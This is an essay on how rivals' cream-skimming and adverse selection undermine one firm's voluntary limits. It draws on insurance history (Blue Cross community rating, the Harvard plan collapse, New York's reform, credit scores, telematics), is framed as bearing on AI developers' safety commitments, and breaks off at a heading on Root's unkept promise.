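# Why one firm's voluntary limits fail when rivals take its best customers, and what this means for AI safety commitments

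## How a rival takes the best customers

A voluntary constraint is a limit that a firm places on itself without being legally required to. Life insurers have agreed not to use genetic tests, employers have stopped asking applicants what they used to earn, and developers of artificial intelligence have refused police and military work or promised to pause under stated conditions. In each case, a competitor that has made no such promise can profit by doing what the firm has given up. Some voluntary constraints have collapsed for that reason, and others have lasted.

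The mechanism is easiest to see in insurance because a policy, unlike a loaf of bread, costs the seller more for some buyers than for others. A car policy costs the insurer little if the driver never crashes and a great deal if she does. Insurers therefore look for predictive features, which they call rating factors. These are facts about a person, such as age or a credit score, that help forecast what that person will cost. Insurers use them to sort customers into classes, as the textbook *Loss Data Analytics* (2018) explains, and charge everyone in a class the same premium.

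An insurer that declines to use a feature charges one pooled price to classes of customers it could have told apart, even though their expected costs differ. Low-cost customers then pay more than they cost, and high-cost customers pay less. A rival that uses the feature can identify the overcharged customers and offer them better terms, which insurers call cream-skimming. This causes adverse selection, in which the first insurer's mix of customers worsens as low-cost customers leave and high-cost ones stay or arrive.

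### Who knows more, the customer or the rival

Most writing on adverse selection concerns a different situation, in which customers know something about themselves that the insurer does not. *Adverse Selection in Insurance Markets* (Siegelman, 2004) gives the example of a man who knows he will die tomorrow. Life insurance priced for the average person looks like a very good deal to him, so people like him buy a lot of it.

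A rival insurer can take a firm's best customers even if those customers don't know they are low-risk. Cather (2018), in *Cream Skimming*, calls this "competition-induced" adverse selection. For example, Blier-Wong (2026), in *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling*, notes that an image of a deteriorating roof may indicate that hail would do more damage there than to a sound one. Suppose one insurer starts to price on such images and a competitor does not. The first insurer now knows more than its competitor about which roofs are sound, so it can draw away their owners with lower quotes, even though the owners have learned nothing about their roofs. Siegelman similarly points out that a driver generally does not know her own credit score, or that it helps predict accidents.

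Siegelman reviewed the empirical studies and found little support for the idea that customers outwit their insurers, and little sign of the "death spirals" that theory makes possible. But in most of those studies, researchers tested whether people who buy more cover turn out to be worse risks than their insurer could have predicted. A null result on that question leaves open what happens when a better-informed competitor enters the market.

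Switching insurers is a much smaller step than going without insurance, so his finding that demand for insurance responds weakly to price doesn't carry over to switching. In work on term life insurance that he cites, a 10% higher price reduced purchases by only 4 or 5%, but that figure measures whether people buy less insurance. In the subsidised Massachusetts health insurance market studied by Kong, Layton and Shepard (2024) in *Adverse Selection and (Un)Natural Monopoly in Insurance Markets*, a plan that raised its monthly price by one dollar lost about 2.4% of its members.

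The remedies also differ. A common rule, which limits every competitor at once, stops a rival from gaining an advantage by using the feature. It doesn't solve the problem of customers knowing more than their insurer, and it may give them more to exploit.

### One hundred drivers

Suppose an insurer has 100 drivers. Seventy cost it an average of 500 a year each, and the other thirty cost 1,500. Claims total 80,000, so the insurer breaks even at a pooled price of 800, ignoring its other expenses. A rival has data that separates the two groups and offers the low-cost drivers a policy at 550. People are slow to shop around, so assume that 30% of the low-cost drivers still with the first insurer switch each year. The high-cost drivers stay because the rival would charge them at least 1,500.

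After one year the insurer has 49 cheap drivers and 30 costly ones, who cost it 69,500 in total, an average of about 880. If it kept its price at 800, it would collect 63,200 and lose 6,300. So it raises the price, which makes the rival's 550 more attractive to the customers who remain.

| Year | Cheap drivers left | Break-even price | Saving from switching to the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 70 | 800 | 250 |
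| 1 | 49 | 880 | 330 |
| 2 | 34 | 967 | 417 |
| 3 | 24 | 1,055 | 505 |
| 4 | 17 | 1,141 | 591 |
| 5 | 12 | 1,218 | 668 |

This is unravelling, the step-by-step collapse of a practice as each departure makes the next more attractive. If anything, the table understates the harm to the insurer. It holds the departure rate at 30% even though the reward for leaving more than doubles, and it leaves out any costly customers who might switch from the rival to get the pooled price.

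Cather builds a similar model. Insurers without enough data charge low-risk and high-risk customers the same premium. An innovator identifies the low-risk customers, who are being overcharged, and offers them a lower price, so the slower insurers end up covering a growing share of high risks. Cather found that American car insurers quickly copied successful pricing innovations because they feared this process. Cather's slow insurers lack the data to price by risk, whereas an insurer bound only by its own promise has the data or could buy it. That insurer also loses customers, but in any year it can stop the loss by quoting low-risk drivers 550 itself.

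He also thinks that restricting new features may work against the interests of many consumers. This view has some support here, since seventy of the hundred drivers are better off with the rival. Anyone who defends the pooled price has to appeal to the interests of the other thirty, or argue that it is wrong to judge people by that feature.

### When the cheap customers stay

Whether the rival's offer works depends on three quantities. The overcharge, g, is the pooled price minus the expected cost of a low-cost customer. The acquisition cost, a, is the rival's cost of winning one customer, including its own margin. The loyalty value, w, is the most a customer would pay to stay, either because switching is inconvenient or because the customer values the constraint.

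The lowest price worth the rival's while is the customer's expected cost plus a. A customer who moves at that price saves g − a, and stays if the saving is no greater than w. The constrained firm therefore keeps its cheap customers when

g ≤ a + w

In the example, g is 300 and a is 50, so w must be at least 250. That is nearly a third of the premium, which is a lot to ask of someone buying car insurance.

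A rival with a much weaker feature might split the same hundred drivers into 70 who cost 760 on average and 30 who cost about 893. The pooled price is still 800, but g is only 40. To cover its costs, the rival would have to quote the 70 cheaper drivers 810, which is more than they already pay, so the constraint survives even if customers have no loyalty.

A promise not to use some feature may therefore cost a firm a lot or almost nothing, depending on how much the feature adds to what the firm already knows. If age, mileage and past accidents already carry most of the information in a credit score, giving up the score leaves g small. The effect also depends on the rest of the pricing method. *Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing* (2025) compared several fairness methods with simply leaving out a sensitive attribute. The resulting prices tended to attract lower-risk customers with conventional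 regression models, but higher-risk ones with XGBoost, a machine-learning method that predicted claims more accurately.

Loyalty also varies from person to person, so the pool can collapse even when average loyalty is above the required level. Suppose that the cheap drivers' loyalty values are spread evenly between 0 and 600, and that people leave as soon as they would be better off doing so. The average is 300, which is above the required 250, but the pool still collapses. Drivers with values below 250 leave first, which raises the break-even price to about 924. Those below about 374 then leave, and this continues until no cheap drivers remain. If the values are spread evenly between 0 and 1,000 instead, the departures eventually stop, with about 65% of the cheap drivers still in the pool and the price near 896. So a firm with a core of very attached customers can keep its constraint at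 a somewhat higher price, while a firm whose customers are all moderately attached may lose all of them.

The usual sources of such strong loyalty are habit and brand. *Optimal Underreporting and Competitive Equilibrium* (2026) models two competing insurers and finds that the one with more loyal customers has less reason to cut its premium, but that the two premiums quickly converge once customers become very sensitive to price. Approval of the constraint itself is a less dependable source of loyalty than it looks. The people with most reason to like a promise not to use credit scores are those with bad credit, who are already getting a bargain, whereas the condition concerns the loyalty of customers with good credit, whom the promise overcharges.

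### Skimming when no insurer can tell the drivers apart

A pool can be in danger even when no company has a feature that predicts risk. *Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets* (Rothschild and Stiglitz, 1976) is known among economists for this result. In its model, customers know their own accident risk but companies do not. Each contract a company offers sets a price and an amount of cover, and each customer buys one contract. A set of contracts is an equilibrium if none of them loses money and no company could add another that would at least break even.

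Suppose everyone holds the same break-even contract. A rival can attract only the good risks by offering slightly less cover at a lower price, because losing a little cover matters less to people who seldom have accidents. In the example of the hundred drivers, suppose every accident costs 10,000, with a yearly chance of 5% for the cheap drivers and 15% for the costly ones. Full cover at the pooled price costs 800. The rival offers a policy that pays only 9,000, for 700. A cheap driver who switches saves 100 and gives up 50 in expected payouts, which is worth it unless he is very averse to risk. A costly driver would save the same 100 but give up 150, so she keeps full cover. The rival's expected claims are 450 per policy, well below the 700 it charges.

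Since a rival can always make an offer of this kind, a pooled contract can never be an equilibrium in the model. Only a pair of contracts can be, with full cover at a high price for the high risks and partial cover for the low risks. When high risks are few, even the pair fails, because a company could profitably tempt everybody back into a pool, and then the market has no equilibrium. Rothschild and Stiglitz mention in a footnote that if companies know each customer's risk, the market splits into separate markets, one for each level of risk. A perfect predictive feature leads to the same result if every insurer uses it.

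The skimming offer works only if the old pooled contract stays on sale. Wilson (1976) dropped that assumption in *A Model of Insurance Markets with Asymmetric Information*, published in final form in 1977. Once the good risks leave, the pooled contract loses money and its seller withdraws it. The costly drivers then buy the rival's policy. With all hundred drivers on it, the policy sells for 700 but costs the rival 720 per driver, a loss of 20 on each. A rival that foresees this does not make the offer. On Wilson's definition, an equilibrium always exists in the simple model. Where Rothschild and Stiglitz found none, the equilibrium is the break-even pooled contract that the low risks like best, which may give less than full cover.

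Rothschild and Stiglitz doubted that a single firm in a competitive market, without collusion or regulation, would take account of such consequences. They thought this kind of foresight suited monopoly or oligopoly better. Mimra and Wambach (2011) later made the idea more precise by adding a stage at which insurers can withdraw contracts after seeing their competitors' offers, and showed that an equilibrium then always exists.

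Voluntary constraints face a more serious difficulty. Wilson's rival holds back because it would have to serve the costly drivers on the same terms once the pooled contract was withdrawn and they came to it. A rival with a predictive feature can instead quote the thirty costly drivers 1,550. The withdrawal then costs it nothing, so foreseeing it gives the rival no reason to hold back. Wilson's argument protects a pool against rivals who know as little as the pool's own insurer, but a firm that has given up a predictive feature faces competitors who still use it.

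Pooling might also last if the people who most value insurance were cheap to insure, as cautious people often are. *Product Design in Selection Markets* (Veiga and Weyl, 2013) showed that this can sustain a pool under competition if the value people place on insurance falls steeply enough as their expected cost rises. That value did not fall steeply enough in the data used to fit the paper's model.

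### Fewer firms left standing

In the driver example, the constrained insurer shrinks. Kong and colleagues asked whether selection can push whole firms out of a market. They studied an exchange that Massachusetts ran for people on low incomes from 2007 to 2014. Four or five insurers each sold one plan there, at a price that could not depend on the buyer's medical risk. Skimming still happened through price, because healthy people were quicker than sick people to move to a cheaper plan. When an insurer cut its price by a dollar, it attracted a healthier membership and its average medical cost fell by about a dollar too, so the cut roughly paid for itself.

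When an insurer cuts its price, the members it gains cost less than its average member. Kong and colleagues call this difference the selection wedge and put it at 20 to 30% of average costs. An insurer can survive only if customers' attachment to it lets it price above the cost of those marginal members by more than the selection wedge plus its fixed costs per member. Selection thus limits the number of firms as a large fixed cost would. In a simple version of the model, with average cost held constant, the market supports six firms when everyone costs the same, two when sick members cost twice as much as healthy ones, and only one when they cost more than about 3.6 times as much. In the Massachusetts data, the costlier half of members cost about four times as much as the cheaper half.

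According to the paper's simulations, the real exchange kept more than one insurer because the state compensated plans for sicker members, gave larger subsidies to more expensive plans, and disallowed prices that were too low. In the simulations, only one insurer remained without such policies, but a price floor just above the market's average cost was enough to keep three firms in the market. There is also some evidence from outside the simulations. Insurers left the Affordable Care Act exchanges when a federal scheme that reimbursed them for very expensive members ended, and the paper attributes about a fifth of the fall in insurers per county between 2014–16 and 2017–18 to the scheme's end. Concentration also has drawbacks, since mergers among health insurers raise premiums, according to a recent review, *Competition in Health Insurance Markets* (Gaynor and Starc, 2026).

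Banning a feature for every firm removes one way of attracting the best customers but leaves others open. In the Massachusetts case, no insurer could price by health, yet each still had reason to undercut the others to attract healthy customers.

### What the constrained firm loses

People who say a firm "cannot afford" its principles may mean any of three losses, only one of which is adverse selection.

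The simplest effect of losing customers is fewer sales. If 21 of the hundred drivers left and were a fair sample, the remaining 79 would still cost the insurer an average of 800 each. The insurer would lose any profit it made on those 21 policies, but it would have no reason to raise its price, so their departure would not cause others to leave.

The loss shown in the table is a more expensive pool of remaining customers, and it is the only loss that is adverse selection. The insurer in the example was making no profit on its policies taken together, so losing a representative sample of its customers would have cost it nothing. But losing 21 customers who were cheap to insure raised its break-even price from 800 to 880. The higher price drives out more of the customers who were holding it down, which raises the break-even price again.

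A firm that loses customers can also lose its competitive position, because the rival that gains them spreads its fixed costs over more customers, learns from their data, and has more to invest in its next product. This can happen even if the departing customers are no cheaper to serve than the rest. An AI developer that turns down a military contract, for example, loses the sale and may lose ground to whichever competitor takes it, but its other customers do not become more expensive to serve.

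## Blue Cross and one premium for everyone

The Blue Cross plans are the standard example of insurers that charged everyone the same premium until rivals took the customers who were cheapest to insure. These non-profit plans, which paid for hospital care, spread across the United States in the 1930s. Blue Shield plans, which covered surgeons' and physicians' fees, followed later. Both used community rating, meaning that everyone in an area paid the same premium regardless of expected claims. By 1959 most Blue Cross plans had abandoned community rating for at least some large employers.

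Commercial insurers certainly won healthy groups from Blue Cross with lower prices. The popular explanation is that this set off a death spiral in the plans' pools, but the evidence for that is much weaker.

### How the plans lost large employers

At first the plans had little competition, because many commercial insurers doubted that hospital or medical costs were an insurable risk, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Market Structure of the Health Insurance Industry*. They expected sick people to buy the most cover, and people to use more care once insured. Blue Cross reduced the first problem by enrolling whole workforces, in which most people were well enough to work.

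The plans never charged everyone quite the same premium. Thomasson (2002), in *Did Blue Cross and Blue Shield Suffer from Adverse Selection?*, explains that they charged groups and individuals different rates, and families more than single people. But an employer whose workers had cost less than average got no discount. The plans said they wanted to bring medical care within everyone's reach. They also benefited from using community rating, because lawmakers let them incorporate as non-profit organisations and exempted them from tax in return.

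Commercial insurers entered the market in the 1940s, after Blue Cross had shown that the business could work. They used experience rating, which bases a group's premium on its past claims, so an employer with a young and healthy workforce could get a better price from them than from Blue Cross. The market was also growing fast, with the share of Americans who had health insurance rising from 9% in 1940 to 68% in 1960. During the Second World War, federal wage controls did not apply to employer-paid health premiums, according to a Richmond Fed history of the industry.

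By 1950 commercial insurers already had 45% of the market. In a national survey covering 1957, about 36% of families had a Blue Cross or Blue Shield policy and 37% had a commercial one. At the end of 1969, the Social Security Administration counted 121.6 million people with hospital cover from insurance companies, or 60% of all enrolments, and 73.2 million with Blue Cross or Blue Shield, or 36%. (These totals count people with two policies twice.) By its count, the companies' share was still about 60% in 1972.

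The Blues were losing share but still growing. Reed and Carr (1969) put the Blues' enrolment at 67.5 million at the end of 1967, so they gained nearly 6 million members in the next two years. By then, however, most plans no longer relied on community rating alone.

Rivals found it especially easy to take employer groups with low claims. A rival that persuaded one employer won hundreds of members at once, so it spent little to recruit each one. The employer could see from its workers' past claims that it was paying too much. Any loyalty patients felt towards Blue Cross mattered less, because the employer chose the insurer.

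Robert Eilers wrote in a 1963 book, which Thomasson quotes, that some of the plans' largest groups had left for commercial insurers. He expected higher rates and further departures to follow. In the 1950s the plans began to experience-rate some groups themselves. Of 78 Blue Cross plans in 1959, only 22 still used community rating alone. Another 13 made an exception only for national accounts, which were typically large firms operating in several states. A further 26 offered experience rating to large groups as an option, and 17 required it for all large groups. The plans gave up community rating first for the groups whose departure would cost them most, and kept it for individuals.

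### What the tax exemption bought

The tax exemption and the discounts that many hospitals gave Blue Cross made it harder to undercut. Suppose that together they left a commercial insurer with costs 10% higher than Blue Cross's for the same group. The commercial insurer could then beat the community rate only for groups whose claims were at least 9% below average. Such an advantage protects a plan against losing groups that are slightly healthier than average, but the healthiest groups can still get a better offer elsewhere.

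These advantages cannot have delayed the change for long, at least for large employers, since commercial insurers had nearly half the market within about a decade of entering it. The tax exemption also didn't reward plans for keeping community rating, because plans that abandoned it for large groups stayed exempt. In 1986 Congress's audit agency, the GAO, reported that the Blues and commercial insurers both experience-rated their large groups, which made up most of their business. Even the Blues' pricing for individuals had come to resemble experience rating. The Blues and commercial insurers still differed somewhat in whom they would accept, and all five commercial insurers in the GAO's test turned down about a third of the high-risk cases. Congress limited the tax exemption that year. The Blues' licensing rules stopped requiring plans to be non-profit in 1994, and several plans then became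 for-profit companies.

### Was there a spiral?

Wendell Potter writes in a commentary on this history that soon only older and sicker people stayed with the community-rated plans. Thomasson tested that idea with the survey of families' insurance and medical spending in 1957. If the Blues were caught in a spiral, their members should have cost much more than those of commercial insurers.

| Type of policy | Family's medical spending in the year | Monthly premium paid |
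|---|---|---|
| Group, Blues | $496 | $7.03 |
| Group, commercial | $460 | $6.27 |
| Individual, Blues | $559 | $7.38 |
| Individual, commercial | $356 | $7.62 |

Among families insured through a group, the difference in medical spending between the Blues' members and those of commercial insurers was small, and it remained small when Thomasson adjusted for age, income, chronic illness and other factors. Members of the two kinds of insurer were similar in age and health. Among people who bought their own policies, the Blues' members spent over 50% more on medical care than commercial insurers' members, yet paid slightly less for their cover.

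The Blues' trouble in the individual market came partly from accepting people whom their rivals refused, and partly from charging everyone the same price. Commercial insurers often required individual applicants to have a physical examination, while the Blues asked only for a statement about their health. A Blue Cross official told Congress in 1954 that applicants sometimes forgot to mention that they were about to go into hospital. The law also required the Blues to offer individual policies to people leaving a group plan, and these members cost the most of all, at $655 a year.

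Siegelman thinks the group figures refute the spiral, and concludes that it was not plausibly the reason the Blues gave up community rating for groups. Thomasson is more cautious. By 1957 some plans were already experience-rating their largest accounts, and she thinks this may be why their group members cost no more than other insurers' members. On that reading, the plans escaped a spiral by giving up community rating for those accounts.

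Her data cover one year, so they cannot show whether the Blues' group members had been getting costlier before the plans changed their pricing. Her attempt to separate adverse selection from the tendency of insured people to use more care also gave statistically weak results. Still, a firm may abandon a constraint long before its pool collapses, once it has lost a few large customers and expects more to leave.

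### Three years at Harvard

Researchers have documented a complete spiral in a Harvard University health plan that competed with close substitutes. Harvard offered its staff a generous Blue Cross and Blue Shield plan with a wide choice of doctors, and several cheaper health maintenance organisations (HMOs), which restrict that choice. Each plan had to accept any employee at the same price. For years Harvard contributed more to the generous plan, so employees who chose it paid only part of the extra cost. In 1995 it began contributing the same amount to every plan.

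Two unions, representing about 3,000 of the roughly 10,000 full-time staff, did not accept the change until 1996. *Paying for Health Insurance* (Cutler and Reber, 1998) uses their members as a comparison group. The table shows how much more a family paid each year for the generous plan than for an average HMO, and the share of families who chose the generous plan.

| Year | Extra cost, staff switched in 1995 | Share in generous plan | Extra cost, staff switched in 1996 | Share in generous plan |
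|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | $519 | 25% | $519 | 11% |
| 1995 | $1,017 | 21% | $522 | 11% |
| 1996 | $2,167 | 14% | $2,167 | 4% |

Harvard's new policy caused the first increase in the extra cost, and the second came mostly from adverse selection. Those who left the generous plan at the first opportunity were on average four years younger than those who stayed. The plan lost money in 1995, so Blue Cross and Blue Shield raised its premium by about 16% after inflation, and more people left. Those who left at the end of 1995 had cost an average of $1,893 that year, compared with $2,648 for those who stayed. The plan lost money again in 1996, and Harvard and the insurer agreed to close it.

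An HMO from the same insurer failed in a similar way. It cut its premium in 1995 to compete under the new system and lost money. When it raised the premium by 16% the next year, two-thirds of its members left.

In an earlier version of the paper, Cutler and Reber estimated that selection made the long-run response to the price change three times as large as the immediate response. A firm that judged the danger by the first year's departures would have badly underestimated it.

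Most of these people moved to another plan on Harvard's list, and few went without insurance. Three of the HMOs added an option to see outside doctors. Cutler and Reber put the cost of losing the generous plan at 2 to 4% of what Harvard had been spending on health insurance. Harvard saved money overall because tougher competition cut its premiums by 5 to 8%, mostly by reducing insurers' profits. As a remedy, Cutler and Reber suggest that the employer contribute more to plans with sicker members. A plan can't arrange that for itself, since the money has to come from whoever sets the rules for all the plans.

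### When New York made the rule compulsory

New York's Blues kept selling community-rated policies to individuals and small employers into the 1990s and accepted everyone who applied, while their competitors did neither. The Blues complained that they had suffered from adverse selection for years, and lawmakers feared that one of them, Empire Blue Cross, would go bankrupt. From April 1993 the state required every insurer in those two markets to accept all applicants and charge them the same price for the same policy, whatever their age or health. Prices could still differ by region and family size. *Did Community Rating Induce an Adverse Selection Death Spiral?* (Buchmueller and DiNardo, 2002) reports that policymakers said the aim was to "level the playing field" for the Blues.

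The limit Blue Cross had adopted voluntarily now applied to its rivals too, but healthy people could still drop their insurance altogether. Many had a reason to, because premiums rose by at least a fifth for about 40% of people with individual policies. One insurer raised its rates for single men under 30 by 170%.

Buchmueller and DiNardo compared insurance coverage in New York with that in Pennsylvania, which passed no such reform, and Connecticut, whose rules were much milder. Coverage among people in small firms fell in New York, and those who remained insured were older on average. But much the same happened in the other two states, and among workers in large firms, whom the law did not affect. For 1991 to 1996, the estimated effect of the law on coverage was almost exactly zero, with a margin of error of nearly three percentage points either way. Over a longer period, starting in 1987,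 coverage fell by about 1.6 points more in New York, but the difference was not statistically significant. Buchmueller and DiNardo prefer the shorter period because New York had begun to fall behind Pennsylvania well before the reform.

People changed the kind of insurance they bought. Among small firms that provided insurance, the share offering an HMO more than doubled in New York, rising about 23 percentage points more than in the other two states. This fits Rothschild and Stiglitz's model, in which low-risk customers end up with partial cover.

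The law did not bring the healthy customers back to the Blues. Based on age, sex and family size, the Blues' members were expected to cost 7.6% more than the state average in 1993, and members of commercial insurers selling traditional policies 7.7% less. By 1996 the Blues' members were expected to cost 8.9% more than the 1993 average, and the commercial insurers' members only 2.8% less. The law narrowed the gap between the two by about a quarter, entirely by giving the commercial insurers costlier members.

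Other states passed weaker laws, many of which let insurers vary prices by health within a band. Ohio's band of 35% either side of a midpoint let an insurer charge its sickest customers more than twice as much as its healthiest. Hall (2000), in *The Structure and Enforcement of Health Insurance Rating Reforms*, drew on interviews with more than 100 regulators, agents and insurance staff in seven states. He found that smaller commercial insurers often left states that moved to community rating, while those with a large market share were often willing to stay if they could raise their average prices. Traditional policies that let patients see any doctor had almost disappeared from the most tightly regulated markets.

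The New York result also does not hold for every kind of health insurance. Curto (2022) studied policies that supplement Medicare, the federal programme for older people, and found that legally required community rating led to substantial adverse selection among people living near a boundary between different pricing rules.

### Is the threat exaggerated?

Siegelman calls adverse selection "an exaggerated threat" and objects to how courts and policymakers use it to justify decisions, often with few facts. In the 1980s, for example, Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Rhode Island charged employers its highest rate if they offered a rival HMO without also offering Blue Cross's own alternative. The rival sued under antitrust law and lost. The court accepted that healthier people would join the HMO and leave Blue Cross with those whose care cost more. Siegelman thinks that without this fear, the court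 would have scrutinized the pricing policy more closely.

He also found reason to doubt some famous spirals. Early mutual life insurance societies charged members of every age the same dues, and according to textbooks, the young left and the societies collapsed. A later study of Canadian societies' accounts found that many were still financially sound in the 1920s. Equal dues were also a voluntary constraint, and they seem to have lasted longer than the textbooks suggest.

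New York supports his case and Harvard counts against it. He accepts that the Harvard plan collapsed, but says that selection against one plan among close substitutes is different from selection against insurance as a whole. This is a fair defence of community rating by law, but it offers little reassurance to a single firm with a voluntary constraint, because that firm's customers can switch to a competitor, as Harvard's employees did.

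Economists also disagree with him about health insurance in general. Geruso and Layton, in a later review, call selection "the central problem" that keeps competitive health insurance markets from working smoothly. Siegelman cites the economist Mark Pauly's remark that if a little adverse selection can make a market unravel, a little consumer inertia can restore it. At Harvard, inertia delayed the generous plan's collapse but didn't prevent it. When the extra cost of that plan doubled, about five in six of the families enrolled in it stayed for the first year.

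### An insurer that held back

Some insurers restrain their prices without any law or public promise. Fleitas, Gowrisankaran and Lo Sasso (2025), in *Reclassification Risk in the Small Group Health Insurance Market*, studied one large American insurer in ten states from 2012 to 2015, before most of the Affordable Care Act's community rating rules reached this market. Their data cover more than 12,000 small employers. The insurer was largely free to change each employer's premium every year as its workers' health changed.

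If one of a firm's five employees developed an illness that cost $25,000 a year, an insurer that passed on the whole cost would raise the premium by $5,000 per employee. Fleitas and colleagues found that the insurer they studied passed on only about 11% of a change in expected claims, which would be $550 per employee. Its premiums for new customers depended much more on health risk. In a comparison of different customers, rather than of the same customers over time, differences in premiums reflected about 68% of the differences in health risk.

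A profit-seeking insurer might do this because employers want protection against a sudden jump in their premiums. It can charge them somewhat more at the start and in return keep later increases small, even for those whose workers fall ill. Customers can still leave, so the insurer also has to cut its price for groups that become healthier, or a rival will take them. Premiums in the data fit this pattern, responding much more when a group's risk fell than when it rose. Fleitas and colleagues infer the arrangement from the prices, since they know of no formal contracts in this market that lasted more than a year.

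This kind of restraint is much less exposed to cream-skimming than Blue Cross's was. Blue Cross overcharged the healthy groups its rivals wanted. This insurer mostly undercharged groups that had become sicker, and a rival pricing by risk would have had to charge those groups more.

The protection lasted only as long as people kept the same insurer. They often changed, and the next insurer could then base their premiums on their current health. Fleitas and colleagues estimated how much income a person would give up each year to be rid of the financial risk from ill health. It came to $4,500 if insurers passed on every change in risk, $3,050 under this insurer's actual pricing, and $1,950 under community rating, which leaves only the risk from bills that patients pay themselves. The insurer's restraint provided a little over half the protection that a community rating law would have given.

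## Car insurers, credit scores and Root's broken promise

American car insurers began using credit-based insurance scores in the mid-1990s, and by 2007 the fifteen largest all used them. In August 2020 Root, a young insurer that bases its prices mainly on how people drive, promised to remove credit scores from its pricing by 2025. Its pricing model still included them in February 2026. Root never dropped the scores, so rivals never had the chance to take its customers because it had done so alone. The case is therefore about why a firm might abandon a voluntary limit before putting it into practice.

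### What a credit score adds

To build a score, a developer takes a large sample of past policies, looks up each customer's credit record as it stood when the policy began, and checks which items in it predicted later claims. These items include late payments, bankruptcies, the age of the customer's accounts, recent applications for credit, and how close the customer is to their credit limits. Most models predict the loss ratio, which is claims divided by premiums. Premiums already reflect age and driving record, so an item that predicts the loss ratio adds information beyond those factors.

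The US Federal Trade Commission's *Credit-Based Insurance Scores* (2007), a study that Congress ordered, has the most detailed public evidence on how much credit scores add to insurers' predictions of claims. It used 1.4 million policies from five insurers, dating from 2000 and 2001, and sorted drivers into ten equal groups by score. For damage to other people's property, the group with the worst scores cost insurers nearly twice as much per year as the group with the best. After adjustment for other standard factors, such as age and driving history, it still cost 1.7 times as much, so those factors did not capture most of what the score predicted.

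A score still predicts little about any one person. The group with the worst scores made more than twice as many collision claims as the group with the best, but its rate was 12 a year per hundred cars, so the great majority of people in it made no such claim in a given year.

Nobody has firmly established why credit history predicts accidents. Careful people may pay their bills on time and drive cautiously. People short of money may claim for small dents that others would pay to fix themselves, or they may drive more miles. The Commission tested whether people with low scores have more accidents because they spend less on maintaining their cars. Maintenance should matter less for new cars, but the gap between the worst and best groups was nearly as large for the newest cars (1.68 times) as for the oldest (1.81 times).

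Critics also object to the effect on minorities. Using credit scores raised the average predicted claims of African Americans by 10% and of Hispanics by 4.2%. The Commission concluded that only a small part of these increases came from scores acting as a proxy for race. In a response published by the Consumer Federation of America (2007), a lawyer at the National Consumer Law Center accused the Commission of playing down its own findings on race.

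The study also gives a rough idea of how much an insurer that gave up scores would overcharge some drivers. Adding scores to the other factors lowered predicted claims for 59% of drivers, by a median of 13%, and raised them for 41%. For a driver paying the pooled price of 800 in the earlier example of a hundred drivers, 13% is an overcharge of 104. A rival with an acquisition cost of 50 could offer her a saving of at most 54, so a loyalty value of 54 would be enough to keep her, compared with the 250 required in the example. But half of the overcharged drivers would be overpaying by more than 13%, and a rival would look for them first.

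### How fast rivals copied Progressive

In the early 1990s the insurer Progressive began selling to lower-risk drivers. It used prediction methods from its other lines of business to find people competitors were overcharging, and offered them the same cover for less. Fair Isaac, the company behind the FICO credit score, released an insurance score for car policies in 1995, and a competitor, ChoicePoint, did so at about the same time. Many established insurers responded to Progressive by developing or buying scores. The Federal Trade Commission thought they would have done so eventually, but that Progressive sped them up.

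Copying was easy because an insurer didn't need its own data or statisticians. By the time of the Commission's study, Fair Isaac was selling scores to about 350 firms, and one of its managers said only six insurers used their own model.

The fear of cream-skimming is much better documented than any damage to insurers that were slow to adopt credit scores. PropertyCasualty360's *5 reasons to embrace telematics for the connected car* (2016), a trade article, claims that insurers that did not adopt scores suffered adverse selection and then merged or went out of business. It gives no names or figures, and insurers merge and close for many other reasons. The Commission wrote that a firm can collapse when a competitor predicts risk much better, but gave no example. Cather uses credit scoring as one of two historical cases to show how quickly insurers adopt a successful pricing innovation. If nearly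 all of them copied it within a few years, there would be few slow adopters to study.

One voluntary constraint did survive among insurers that used credit scores. The Federal Trade Commission found that some of them used scores to price new customers' policies but not renewals, because they did not want to damage their relationship with existing customers. A customer whose credit had worsened therefore kept a price that no rival using scores would want to match. Some insurers would update a customer's score on request, which gave people whose credit had improved less reason to leave. The health insurer that Fleitas and colleagues studied showed similar restraint.

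Competition over data may also waste money. An insurer learns a customer's age, gender and marital status at almost no cost, but it has to buy credit data. *Notes on Risk Classification* (2023) argues that competition will force insurers to buy more of this kind of data than is efficient, raising costs for consumers overall. An insurer may need a score just to keep its existing customers, even if the score does nothing to reduce accidents. The Commission, however, considered scores fairly cheap and warned that a ban might lead insurers to spend more on developing substitutes.

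### Discounts for being monitored

Cather's second case is telematics, in which insurers price policies using records of how people drive. A device in the car or an app on the driver's phone records details like hard braking and the time of day. Insurers usually need the driver's consent, so they offer discounts to drivers who agree.

In *Buying Data from Consumers* (2021), Jin and Vasserman studied a programme at a major American car insurer in which drivers accepted brief monitoring in exchange for a possible discount on later premiums. They compared the insurer's records with its competitors' prices and found that safer drivers were more likely to volunteer, and that volunteers became 30% safer while monitored. This improvement in driving is an advantage over credit scores, which mostly shift costs from one group of drivers to another. According to the NBER's summary of the research, *Voluntary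 Self-Monitoring in the Auto Insurance Market* (2021), volunteers' premiums fell and the insurer's profits rose.

An insurer that does not ask for driving data can lose good drivers to one that does, even if the second insurer doesn't know in advance who they are. Suppose two insurers each have a hundred drivers like those in the earlier example, and both charge 800. The second then offers 550 to anyone whose recorded driving proves safe. The first insurer's drivers who are cheap to insure can save 250 by switching and agreeing to monitoring, while its costly drivers have no reason to volunteer.

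The first insurer may also gain costly drivers. If 20 of the second insurer's cheap drivers volunteer, its 80 unmonitored customers cost an average of 875. If it raises their price to 875, they can save 75 by moving to the first insurer, which still charges 800 without screening them. Only the costly drivers among them have no cheaper alternative.

In practice, many drivers were reluctant to sign up for monitoring. Jin and Vasserman found that this reluctance forced the insurer to offer large discounts. In another version of the paper, they concluded that it also kept the pool of unmonitored drivers from unravelling. A customer who dislikes monitoring will give up some savings to avoid it, which has the same effect as loyalty for an insurer that does not monitor.

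Telematics data is also harder for competitors to obtain than a credit score, because the insurer that collects it can keep it private. Jin and Vasserman modelled a rule that would let drivers take their data to other insurers. In their model, the original insurer would have less reason to collect the data, so it would monitor fewer drivers and consumers would be worse off.

Established insurers have a further reason to move slowly. Root argued in its 2021 annual report that pricing all existing customers by telematics would mean discounts for safe drivers and surcharges for risky ones, some of whom would leave. In the example of a hundred drivers, cutting the price to 550 for all seventy cheap drivers would cost the insurer 17,500 a year, while losing 21 of them would cost it 6,300 in the first year. Unless the insurer could also charge the costly drivers more, it would at first lose less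 money by letting some cheap drivers leave.

### Root's promise

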